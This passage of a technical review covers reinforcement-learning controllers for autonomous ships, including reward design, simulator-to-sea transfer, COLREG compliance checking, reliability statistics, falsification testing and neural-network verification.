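| Lies still for the whole run | −1,000 |
| Hits something | −10,000 |

Early in training, a policy crashes often. If it crashes on one attempt in six, its average score is 5/6 × 800 − 1/6 × 10,000 = −1,000, the same as for lying still. This calculation ignores discounting and any reward collected before a crash. A policy that crashes more often than that would score better by not setting off. But a policy that lies still gets no experience of the far end of the course, so it may never learn that sailing can score higher.

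Larsen and colleagues then cut the collision penalty to 1,000, removed the penalty for being close to obstacles, and simplified the rest:

reward = u/Umax × (1 + cos(heading error))/2 × 1/(cross-track error + 1) − 1

The best possible score per step is now zero, and a ship that stays still loses one point every second. On the hardest training course, average progress rose from near zero to 84 per cent for DDPG and 90 per cent for TD3.

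However, all four policies did badly among the small islands of Sorbuoya, a simulated stretch of the Norwegian coast where PPO had previously coped. The training obstacles had an average radius of 300 metres, while some of these islands were only 30 to 50 metres across. A small island might not block a whole sector until the ship was very close, and it could disappear from the observations when it lay between two sectors. The policies had no memory, so they then acted as if the island did not exist. Larsen and colleagues think the old closeness penalty had hidden this flaw by making the ship keep well clear of everything. The simpler reward improved learning but removed that safety margin.

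The comparison of algorithms is less conclusive than the comparison of rewards. PPO ran with settings close to those used in earlier work on the same problem, while SAC ran with the software's defaults. DDPG used a discount factor of 0.98, which reduces a reward 50 seconds away to 36 per cent of its value and gives almost no weight to rewards at the end of an 800-second voyage. The researchers acknowledge that the other algorithms might have matched PPO with tuning.

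### How a conventional planner would pass the ferry

Many conventional systems use geometry to avoid collisions. Suppose a container ship is heading north at 5 metres per second. A ferry 1,000 metres to the north and 1,000 metres to the east is heading west at the same speed, so the two would meet after 200 seconds. If the container ship turns 30 degrees to either side, it clears the ferry by 366 metres, passing behind it after a turn to starboard or ahead of its bow after a turn to port. Geometry alone gives no reason to prefer either turn, but Rule 15 favours the turn to starboard.

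*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem. For each nearby ship, the planner calculates a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would cause a collision if the other ship kept its course and speed. The planner's chosen velocity can lie on either side of this set, and the encounter type under COLREG determines which side is allowed. The planner then selects the permitted velocity closest to the one in the voyage plan. It widens each velocity obstacle to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed, and it covers shallow water with circles treated as stationary obstacles.

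If no velocity is permitted, the planner orders the ship to stop. An engineer can trace every such decision to a particular constraint. Patil and colleagues object that learned policies lack this transparency and need large amounts of training data. But the constraints in their own method apply to the velocity the planner selects, and not necessarily to those the ship passes through while reaching it. Their tests, too, were simulations.

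Larsen and colleagues concede that they needed an accurate model of the ship to build their simulator, although reinforcement learning is meant to remove that need. Designers can also combine reinforcement learning with model predictive control, for instance by letting a learning program tune the controller's ship model while the explicit constraints stay in place.

### Sim2Sea: from a simulator to a 17-ton vessel

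In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined a learned policy with velocity obstacles and tested the system at sea. Once a second, the policy picks one of 18 headings spaced 20 degrees apart, and a PID controller steers the ship toward it. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes recent observations in sequence and can infer the ship's momentum and the current from them. A second network processes a map-like image of the coast and nearby vessels.

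Before the policy chooses a heading, a separate routine removes any that velocity obstacles or the coastline make unsafe. This mask, a simple safety filter, roughly halved the training needed. With the five-step horizon that Cui and colleagues give as an example, it would cover only about 26 metres ahead at the trial speed of 10 knots. Their formula also produces no heading if all 18 are unsafe, a case for which Patil and colleagues specify a stop.

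The simulator can run 65,536 vessels at once and calculates 50 commands for each in 0.028 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers varied the simulator's conditions during training, a technique called domain randomisation, to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the sea. They added small errors to the observations and commands, and changed the direction and strength of the current for each run.

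The study compared four controllers in simulated areas of 2 by 2 kilometres, each with three fixed and three moving obstacles. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal safely and in time.

| Controller | Coastline | Port entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learned policy with COLREG in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| Learned policy with velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% |
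| Velocity obstacles alone, no learning | 70% | 67% |

The percentages appear to rest on about 30 runs each, so the 10-point lead on the coastline could be luck. The gap between 90 and 47 per cent is too large to be luck, and it suggests that velocity obstacles help more as a mask on the actions than as a penalty in the reward. The results are weaker evidence on how learning compares with conventional control, because the only controller without learning was a basic one that ignored the ship's inertia. The study did not test model predictive control or a planner like that of Patil and colleagues.

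For the sea trial, the researchers installed the policy, without further training, on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel with twin water jets. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin and could take over at any time. The vessel reached its goals without a collision. A version trained without domain randomisation weaved from side to side. A version without the sequence of past observations steered erratically and collided, even with the mask on.

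The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can handle a real vessel's inertia and real currents. It is weaker evidence about perception, because the coast and the fixed obstacles existed only in software, so the policy had perfect information about them. Data on real traffic came from the position reports that ships broadcast by radio. Cui and colleagues publish the vessel's tracks but no success rate at sea. The reward they describe contains no COLREG term, so the trial does not show that the policy follows those rules.

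According to Cui and colleagues, most earlier transfers from simulation to water took place in laboratories or other confined settings, with craft such as a wind-powered boat in a basin and a small spherical robot in a tank. They believe theirs was the first successful transfer to a vessel of this size.

### One policy for many vessels in a port

Lin, Zhang and Yuen (2026), in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports*, trained a single policy for a group of identical small vessels. Each vessel runs its own copy and uses only its own sensors. The policy network has a memory and outputs a forward speed and a rate of turn.

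Training followed a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The policy started in open water modelled on Los Angeles, moved to crowded channels based on Singapore, and finished in a copy of Rotterdam with wind, waves and dense traffic. It advanced to the next stage when it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs. The 5 million training steps took six to eight hours on one workstation.

The trained policy reached its target in 96.2 per cent of runs in Los Angeles, 90.5 per cent in Singapore and 85.6 per cent in Rotterdam, and collided in 2.1, 4.0 and 6.3 per cent respectively. In Rotterdam, a standard PPO policy without memory or curriculum collided in 16.8 per cent of runs, SAC in 18.1 per cent and DDPG in 34.5 per cent. The improvement is large, but at a rate of 6.3 per cent, a ferry making twenty crossings a day would average more than one collision daily. Real crossings are usually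 easier than these simulated ones, but the policy still appears far from ready for service.

Lin and colleagues describe COLREG as a hard constraint, but their reward includes the rules only as bonuses and penalties, which other terms can outweigh. The balance of the terms is also puzzling, because the vessel receives up to 1 point at every step for pointing at its target but only 1 point for arriving, and it loses only 1 for a collision. As written, the formula gives a higher total reward for pointing at the target until time runs out than for reaching it. Since the policy did usually arrive, the software may scale the terms in a way that the formula omits.

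When vessels share a policy, each vessel's experience improves all the others. They also share the same weaknesses, so if one vessel fails to handle an encounter, the rest would probably fail to handle it too. In a fleet, this is a common-cause failure, like contaminated fuel stopping every engine at once.

### Berthing

Berthing is an attractive task for a learned controller because a ship close to a quay moves slowly, drifts sideways and responds poorly to its rudder. In *Collision probability reduction method for tracking control in automatic docking / berthing*, Wakita, Akimoto and colleagues (2022) used the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3 to train a controller that keeps a ship on a planned berthing track with a lower risk of collision.

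A full-sized Japanese ferry has also berthed automatically. According to The Motorship's *First auto berthing using large car ferry*, a group that included Mitsui E&S Shipbuilding and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines tested its system on the 11,410-tonne Sunflower Shiretoko at Oarai in March and April 2021. However, a conventional controller can also follow a berthing track, so the trial does not show that a learned policy has berthed a ferry.

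### Choosing how many generators to run

Reinforcement learning can also manage machinery. A small example uses Q-learning, the method from which the deep Q-network developed. Instead of a network, it keeps a table with a value, Q, for each action in each situation. After every action it updates the entry:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

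Suppose a ship needs 450 kilowatts and has two 500-kilowatt generators. The program loses 2 points for fuel in each interval it runs one generator and 3 points when it runs both. With a discount of 0.9, the table settles at −20 for one generator and −21 for two, so the program runs one. Then a bow thruster starts, the single generator trips on overload, and the ship blacks out, which loses the program another 500 points. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the program faces the same choice once power returns, the entry for one generator changes to −20 + 0.1 × (−502 − 18 + 20), or −70. The program now runs both generators, because the entry for two is still −21.

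With the 500-point penalty for a blackout, running the second generator is worth the extra point of fuel only if it prevents, on average, more than one blackout per 500 intervals. That penalty might suit a ship whose engineers can restore power in a minute. If nobody is aboard and the ship would drift until a tug arrived, the designer might set the penalty at 50,000 points, and the second generator would then be worth running if it prevented more than one blackout per 50,000 intervals. A reward that suits a crewed ship can therefore be wrong for the same ship without its crew.

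### Learned control in commercial service

None of these studies reports a learned policy steering a ship in commercial service, and it is unclear whether any ship sails that way. In these studies, the largest vessel to use a learned policy at sea was the 17-ton craft in the Sim2Sea trial, which had an operator aboard.

A ship described as "AI-powered" may have a network that recognises boats in camera images, a program that suggests a course to the officer on watch, or a policy that sets the rudder. The developer's technical documents would have to specify whether reinforcement learning produced the controller, and whether the controller's output goes to the steering gear or only to a screen.

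## Reliability and how much evidence it takes to show it

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a required function for a stated time under stated conditions. For a learned controller on a ferry, this might be the probability of staying at least 400 metres from every other ship during one crossing, with the wind below 12 metres per second and the radar working. If the controller does this in 998 crossings out of 1,000, its reliability is 0.998 for one crossing. Its reliability over 500 crossings is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 0.37. A reliability figure therefore means very little without a stated time and conditions.

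The best way to express a reliability requirement depends on the system's job. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a failure rate for a system in continuous control, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system. A rate per hour suits a learned course-keeper, but failures per encounter are more informative for collision avoidance, because a month in empty ocean does not test it.

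### Reliability, average performance, robustness and safety

Suppose controller A passes other ships at 900 metres on average but comes within 50 metres once in 100 encounters. Controller B averages 600 metres and never comes closer than 400. B is more reliable, even though A has the better average. A training reward is also an average, so a policy with an excellent score can still have a few dangerous encounters.

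Robustness is the amount by which conditions can change before a system stops working. If B starts hitting things as soon as the wind exceeds 12 metres per second, it is reliable within its stated conditions but not robust. The MASS Code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), also distinguishes reliable systems, which perform their functions up to the next planned maintenance, from robust ones, which work under adverse conditions.

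Safety means avoiding harm, which a controller can do without being reliable. The simulated policies that stopped in front of an obstacle and stayed there almost never hit anything, but they were useless for getting a ship to its destination. A controller can also be reliable but unsafe. If its designers set the minimum passing distance at 50 metres, it may keep that distance every time and still endanger a loaded tanker that needs far more room.

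### Random, systematic and systemic failures

Under the Code, a risk assessment should cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. IMO defines systematic and systemic failure, but the Code's definitions chapter has no entry for "random". Engineers normally use the word for physical breakdowns that happen at unpredictable times, such as a rudder-angle sensor failing from corrosion.

A systematic failure is "the consequence of inadequate work processes". For example, a team might build a simulator without any tugs towing barges. A policy trained in it may steer between a tug and its barge, across the towline, and every ship that runs the policy would have this flaw from its first day in service.

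A systemic failure comes from the structure of the whole system, including interactions nobody foresaw. Suppose a radar tracker loses its targets for two seconds whenever the ship turns sharply, as its specification allows. The policy treats a missing target as open water, so it turns back towards the ship it was avoiding. The tracker and the policy both work as designed, but the combination causes a collision.

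Learned policies do not fit these definitions well. A network may mishandle a rare encounter even though its developers followed every procedure, and it is then hard to say which work process was inadequate.

### Why a network has no failure rate of its own

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) explains why software differs from machinery. Hardware wears out, breaks or is damaged by its surroundings, whereas software faults are present from the start. For any given input and internal state, the program is either right or wrong. Its failures look random only because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order.

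An engineer can apply Eriksen's offshore failure rate, with some caution, to similar pumps on another ship. But a trained policy's failure rate depends on the traffic as well as the network. A policy that mishandles only tugs with barges may run for years without failing on a route where they are rare, and fail weekly on one where they are common.

Pumps on different ships mostly fail at different times, but a weakness in a shared policy affects every ship that uses it. A second computer running the same network will also make the same mistake as the first. The owner's one advantage is being able to send a corrected policy to every ship, though that policy then needs its own evidence of reliability.

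### From 99 per cent to one in 10,000

If a controller fails with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A controller that succeeds in 99 per cent of encounters has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of failing at least once in 20 encounters. A ferry with this controller that makes 20 crossings a day and meets one ship on each would average one failure every five days. Not every failure would lead to a collision, because the other ship may get out of the way. Even at one failure in 10,000 encounters, this ferry would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year.

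To demonstrate such a rate, testers can run the formula backwards. Suppose a controller completes n trials without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Showing that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The ferry would take four years to meet that many ships. Each Sim2Sea percentage is based on roughly 30 runs, and even a perfect score over 30 runs would leave failure rates of up to about 10 per cent possible.

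A failure during the tests does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of trials that testers need.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to claim at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they restart the count after each failure and stop once they reach 30,000 trials in a row without one, they will eventually pass a controller that is not good enough.

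If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next m trials all succeed, after n successes in a row, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 encounters without a failure, the chance of another 30,000 without one is therefore about one half. Ten ferries sharing the policy would meet 73,000 ships in their first year, and the chance of no failure in those encounters is about 29 per cent.

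### Four assumptions behind the count

The calculation treats the trials as independent. Most trained policies respond identically to identical inputs, so repeating a test exactly adds no information, and near-copies add little. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the size of each group of similar trials and r is the correlation within it. If the 30,000 trials consist of 300 basic encounters with 100 small variations each, and r is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 900. The same dependence makes failures cluster in service. A policy that performs poorly in fog may run for months without trouble and then fail several times in one morning.

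The test encounters must also resemble those the ship will meet. If a policy fails in 0.1 per cent of easy encounters and 5 per cent of hard ones, and a tenth of the test encounters are hard, it will fail in 0.59 per cent of all test encounters. In a busy strait where half the encounters are hard, the same policy will fail in 2.55 per cent, more than four times as often. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because there was no way to measure how demanding an environment was. Tests in open water are therefore poor evidence of how reliable a controller will be in a port.

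Simulation can supply the number of trials needed. Based on its published figures, Sim2Sea's simulator could calculate the ship motions for 30,000 ten-minute encounters in seconds, although running the policy would take extra time. But more simulated trials will not reveal a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a policy completes 30,000 simulated encounters and 300 real ones without failing. The simulated record suggests a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, but relying on that figure means trusting the simulator. The sea trials alone can only rule out rates above one in 100.

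Finally, the policy must stay the same, because retraining can change a network's response to every encounter, including those it used to handle well. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem for ordinary software, where an attempted repair may introduce a new fault and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure. Testers can still use the earlier record to choose what to retest, but they cannot simply add the new trials to the old ones. Under the MASS Code, software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey of the ship.

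### The limits of testing, and the replies

The same problem arises in aviation at much higher levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to about ten billion hours between failures on average. One copy tested continuously would take an average of about 1.1 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies tested at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

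They then considered whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

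Using several different programs and letting them vote does not solve the problem either, because it is hard to show that the programs fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained in the same simulator would probably share weaknesses too, since the simulator left out the same situations for all of them.

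Ships may not need to meet aviation's reliability targets. The Code requires the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the owner and the national authority agree on the criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that conventional ships fail in one encounter in 100,000. Showing that a controller does as well would take 300,000 trials without a failure, which is far too many to run at sea but easy for a fast simulator.

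Butler and Finelli acknowledge that systems with infrequent inputs need less test time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their average test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to about 32 years for one input per hour and 16 months for one input per day. A ship meets other ships only a few times an hour or a day, but each encounter is a sequence of hundreds of observations and commands, so testing one takes more computing than testing a single input. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection about slow systems in general, and add that testers must check whether each answer is right.

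Faster computers have since weakened the objection about computing time but not the one about checking answers. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but argue that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the program that decides whether each result is correct. An oracle that counts only collisions as failures would pass a policy that regularly cuts across the bows of ships it should give way to.

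The 2011 article also describes two opposing replies. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether and want better development practices instead. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and conclude that aviation authorities were right to certify software without it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both. They argue that even choosing between development practices depends on which makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

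Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this measurement, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

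IEC 61508, a general safety standard that the MASS Code refers to, includes statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends these tests for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Ashmore's position seems the most useful for learned collision avoidance. Each encounter has a beginning and an end, testers can generate many of them, and one failure in 10,000 is a modest target by aviation standards. A developer who claims that rate should be able to produce the trials to support it. It is harder to show that the simulated encounters, and the oracle that judges them, are good enough for the measured failure rate to indicate reliability at sea.

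### Collision avoidance with noisy sensors

Robustness is easier to measure than reliability, because testers can worsen one condition until the controller fails. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024), in *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, did this by increasing sensor noise. They simulated a 175-metre container ship with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The ship followed a straight path blocked by one fixed obstacle of 100 metres radius, and a DDPG policy set the rudder angle once a second.

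In each training run, the researchers added random errors to the distance readings, with a variance between 0 and 25 square metres. At the upper end, a typical error was about 5 metres. One policy received the variance as an extra input, while another received only the noisy readings.

The study used two measures of robustness. When the lidar first detected the obstacle, the ship had to be within 12.7 metres of its path, which is half the ship's width. At its closest point to the obstacle, the ship had to be more than 12.7 metres away. The researchers then raised the noise until the ship broke one of these limits.

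The policy that received the noise level stayed within both limits up to a variance of 58, which is 132 per cent above the highest value in training. The other policy broke the distance limit at 44, or 76 per cent above. These percentages look large partly because variance is the square of the typical error. The typical error rose from 5 metres to 7.6 metres for the first policy (52 per cent) and to 6.6 metres for the second (33 per cent).

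The first policy made wider turns when the noise was higher. Its measured distance from the obstacle grew from 40 metres without noise to 64 metres at a variance of 60. For the second policy, the measured distance fell from 32 metres to 11 at a variance of 50. But Lee and colleagues report that this policy made much the same manoeuvre at every noise level, so its true distance should hardly have changed.

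The distance measure may explain the contradiction. According to the study, the same manoeuvre was more likely to trigger the collision check during training when the noise was high, which implies that the check used the noisy lidar readings. If the robustness measure used them too, more noise would lower the smallest reading even on an identical track. The published numbers fit this explanation, since the fall is between 2.5 and 2.9 times the typical error at every noise level. The 76 per cent figure may therefore overstate how fragile the second policy was. The first policy's wider turns are still a real difference, and a sensible response to poor sensors.

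The study gives margins in metres for one fixed obstacle and does not estimate the probability of failure in traffic. The simulated sea had no wind or waves, and the errors affected distances but not angles. Fog or spray can make a lidar miss an obstacle or report one that is not there, which simple random errors in distance do not reproduce.

More recent studies have tested policies in harder conditions more than in unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues tested their policy in the same simulated Rotterdam where it had trained. The Sim2Sea vessel encountered real currents for the first time in its 2026 trial, but the trial gave no success rate at sea, so it does not show how much reliability the policy lost outside its simulator.

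### Detecting departure from the design domain

A reliability figure applies only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), so the system has to detect when the ship leaves it. A detector based on fixed limits for wind, waves or traffic is easy to inspect, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Suppose the training data had an average wind of 6 metres per second and an average sideways drift of 0.3, and the two usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9. The ship now measures a strong wind but very little drift, each two standard deviations from its average. Neither value is alarming alone. A common measure of unfamiliarity, the squared Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account:

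distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

Here a and b are the deviations from average, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. If wind and drift are both two deviations high, the result is about 4. If wind is two deviations high and drift is two deviations low, the result is 80, which is unusual. The cause may be a current pushing against the wind or a broken sensor, and the detector can raise an alert without identifying which.

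Other detectors examine the controller or the ship's response. Developers can train several networks from different starting points and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. This fails when the networks all give the same wrong answer. Another method predicts the ship's next movement and compares it with the measured one. It can reveal a jammed rudder that no sensor reports, but only after the ship has begun to go the wrong way.

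Any detector can raise false alarms or miss a real departure from the ODD. Suppose a ship is outside its ODD in one ten-minute period out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these periods but raises an alarm in 1 per cent of normal ones. Over 100,000 periods, nearly two years at sea, it would give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and miss 5 departures. Only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. A shore crew watching ten such ships would get about 14 false alarms a day. A less sensitive setting might reduce the false alarms to 100 but miss 20 departures instead of 5.

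Some detectors depend on information that can be wrong. In the Strathclyde study, the simulator supplied the exact noise level, but a real ship would have to estimate it. When Lee and colleagues set the policy's noise input to zero and gave it very noisy readings, its rudder commands resembled those for a perfect sensor, apart from some jitter. A noise estimate that was far too low would therefore remove the policy's extra caution when the readings were noisy.

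The policy and the detector may also fail together. If the policy fails in one in ten departures from its operational design domain (ODD), the detector misses one in 20, and these failures are independent, both will fail in about one in 200 departures. But if the policy and the detector learned from the same data, the detector may miss the departures that the policy handles worst, and the chance of both failing could be as high as one in 20.

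Testers must also show that the detector is reliable. By the rule of 3/n, showing that it misses at most 5 per cent of departures takes about 60 departures without a miss. Testers can stage 60 cases of fog or strong current, but the result applies only to the kinds of departure they thought to include.

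## Testing, verification and approval

Before testers can count failures over thousands of simulated encounters, they need a program that decides whether the ship obeyed COLREG. This program is difficult to write because the rules address human seafarers, as *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out. The rules say that a vessel should proceed at a safe speed, take substantial avoiding action and pass at a safe distance. An officer can judge what "safe" and "substantial" mean in a particular encounter, but testers have to give the program numerical thresholds for these terms.

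### From a traffic rule to a formula

Signal temporal logic turns a requirement about measurements over time into a score. Suppose a ship must always stay more than 400 metres from a ferry, and its distance readings are 900, 620, 430 and 510 metres. The margins are 500, 220, 30 and 110 metres. The score for "always" is the smallest margin, 30 metres. The score for "eventually", which needs only one good reading, would be the largest, 500 metres. Joining two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of their scores, joining them with "or" gives the larger, and "not" reverses a score's sign. The score is positive if the ship met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much.

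Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, expressed the COLREG rules for two power-driven vessels in temporal logic. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues adapted their formulas in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. With their settings, the duty to give way in a crossing becomes

always [ a crossing lasts 60 s → eventually (60–135 s) turned more than 20° to starboard, and eventually (60–210 s) off the collision course ]

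The times run from the start of the encounter. Each ship has a protected circle with a radius of 900 metres, so two ships are on a collision course if keeping their course and speed would bring them within 1,800 metres of each other. The formula also has a time horizon of seven minutes, which excludes ships that are still far apart.

Researchers chose these numbers from knowledge of open-sea navigation, not from COLREG, and different values could change whether the same manoeuvre counts as compliant. The formula also covers only part of the rules. It does not check fog signals or lights, and Müller and colleagues did not test the stand-on ship's duty to hold its course.

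### One crossing in numbers

Müller and colleagues convert every margin into seconds so that they can compare angles with speeds. They divide angles by the ship's fastest rate of turn, about 0.86 degrees per second, and speeds by its greatest acceleration, 0.12 metres per second squared.

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 10 metres per second, and another ship is approaching from starboard, heading west at the same speed. Both are 4,200 metres from the point where their tracks cross. They would collide in 420 seconds, so the encounter begins now. If neither ship changes course for 60 seconds, the encounter counts as persistent and the container ship has to act.

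The ship puts its rudder hard to starboard. At 135 seconds it has turned 38.7 degrees, which is 18.7 more than required, so it scores 18.7/0.86, or about 22 seconds. It steadies after a turn of 64 degrees. At 210 seconds the two ships are on course to pass about 2,140 metres apart. Their relative velocity would have to change by 3.3 metres per second to put them back on a collision course, which gives a score of 3.3/0.12, or 27. The formula joins the two conditions with "and", so the manoeuvre gets the lower score, 22.

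| Manoeuvre | Closest distance | Turn score | Collision-course score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turn | 0 m | −23 | −17 | −23 |
| Turn of 29° | 1,100 m | +9 | −17 | −17 |
| Turn of 64° | 2,140 m | +22 | +27 | +22 |

The 29-degree turn satisfies the first condition and fails the second. Many officers would accept a pass at 1,100 metres, but the 900-metre circles make it a violation. On this condition, a ship that passes at 1,100 metres gets the same score, −17, as one that hits the other vessel, because "eventually" keeps the best value in the window. For both ships, that value comes at 60 seconds, when the collision is still six minutes away.

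### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely produce a dangerous encounter. Falsification uses the score to search for one, changing the scenario step by step until the score falls below zero.

Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, uses a second learning program to look for ways the controller can fail. That program controls the surroundings, such as the movements of other ships or the sensor noise, and earns a reward for causing a failure. It loses points for improbable events, so it tends to find the most likely failures. Researchers later used the method to test the collision-avoidance system of an autonomous ferry.

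Torben and colleagues (2023) tested vessel controllers against traffic rules using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried scenarios and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If a controller scores 22, 15 and 4 against ships travelling at 6, 8 and 10 metres per second, the model might predict 19, give or take 2, for a ship at 7, and −5, give or take 8, for a ship at 12. The next simulation should use the faster ship, because a failure there is likely but unconfirmed. Choosing scenarios this way reduces the number of simulations needed, which is useful when each one is slow.

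Torben and colleagues tested existing controllers. Müller and colleagues instead feed the failures back into training. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It places the two ships and a goal at random, in positions likely to produce a crossing, a head-on meeting or an overtaking.
2. An optimiser proposes a sequence of accelerations and turns for the other ship, and the simulator runs the current policy against it.
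3. If no encounter occurs, the optimiser changes the sequence to bring one about. If one does, it tries to lower the policy's score. It stops at the first violation or after 320 attempts.
4. The scenario joins a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest. After 16 new scenarios, the policy trains on random draws from the pool, using PPO.

The third step deals with the fact that a ship automatically satisfies an "if … then" rule when the "if" part never happens. For example, a policy could obey the give-way rule by never meeting another ship. The other ship must also obey the rules, holding its course when it is the stand-on vessel and turning to starboard in a head-on meeting, so that it cannot cause a violation by steering into the policy's ship.

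The researchers compared three optimisers with a baseline policy trained on random traffic. They tuned the PPO settings over 90 runs to favour the baseline and used the same settings for the other policies. They trained every policy for 20 million steps and ran the experiment with ten random seeds. The final tests used 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the pools of counterexamples.

| | Baseline | Trained on counterexamples |
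|---|---|---|
| **Random scenarios** | | |
| Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Had an encounter | 21% | 33–38% |
| Obeyed the rule in those encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Broke the rule, share of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| **Counterexamples** | | |
| Obeyed the rule in encounters | 36% | 72–73% |
| Broke the rule, share of all runs | 42% | 13% |

In random traffic, the improvement from 78 to about 90 per cent overstates the gain, because the new policies got into more encounters and violations as a share of all runs fell only slightly. On the counterexamples, violations fell by more than two thirds, but these scenarios came from the pools the new policies had trained on, while the baseline had not been trained on anything like them. All three optimisers gave similar results, so the choice of search method seems to matter little.

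The policies reached the goal much less often, however. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, but a ship must do both to be commercially useful. The time limit may be part of the reason for the missed goals. A run lasts 20 minutes and the goal is about 10 kilometres away, so a ship must average more than 8 metres per second, and a wide turn uses up time.

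A policy that breaks the rule in one encounter out of ten fails 1,000 times as often as one that breaks it once in 10,000. Falsification cannot establish a failure rate that low, because it searches for difficult scenarios, while the sample-size calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble real traffic. If a search finds no failures, that shows only that this optimiser found none in this many attempts. But falsification's advantage over random testing grows as failures become rarer, because each search takes roughly the same effort while random testing takes longer to find a failure.

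Müller and colleagues limited the study to two vessels on the open sea. With three vessels, a ship may have to hold its course for one that is overtaking it and give way to another that is crossing, so it must break one of the formulas. Officers use their judgement to resolve such conflicts. Testers will need formulas that a ship can satisfy in busy waters, which Müller and colleagues leave to future work.

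### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a range. Take a tiny network with one input x and the output

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

where a positive output turns the rudder to starboard. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first term lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0 and 0.1. The output must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6. This proves that the rudder goes to starboard for all the infinitely many inputs in the range, which no number of tests could do.

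The true range of the output is 0.4 to 0.5. The calculated range is wider because the calculation assumes the worst value for each term separately. In a large network, these overestimates build up until the range is too wide to prove anything useful. Exact methods avoid this, but their computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

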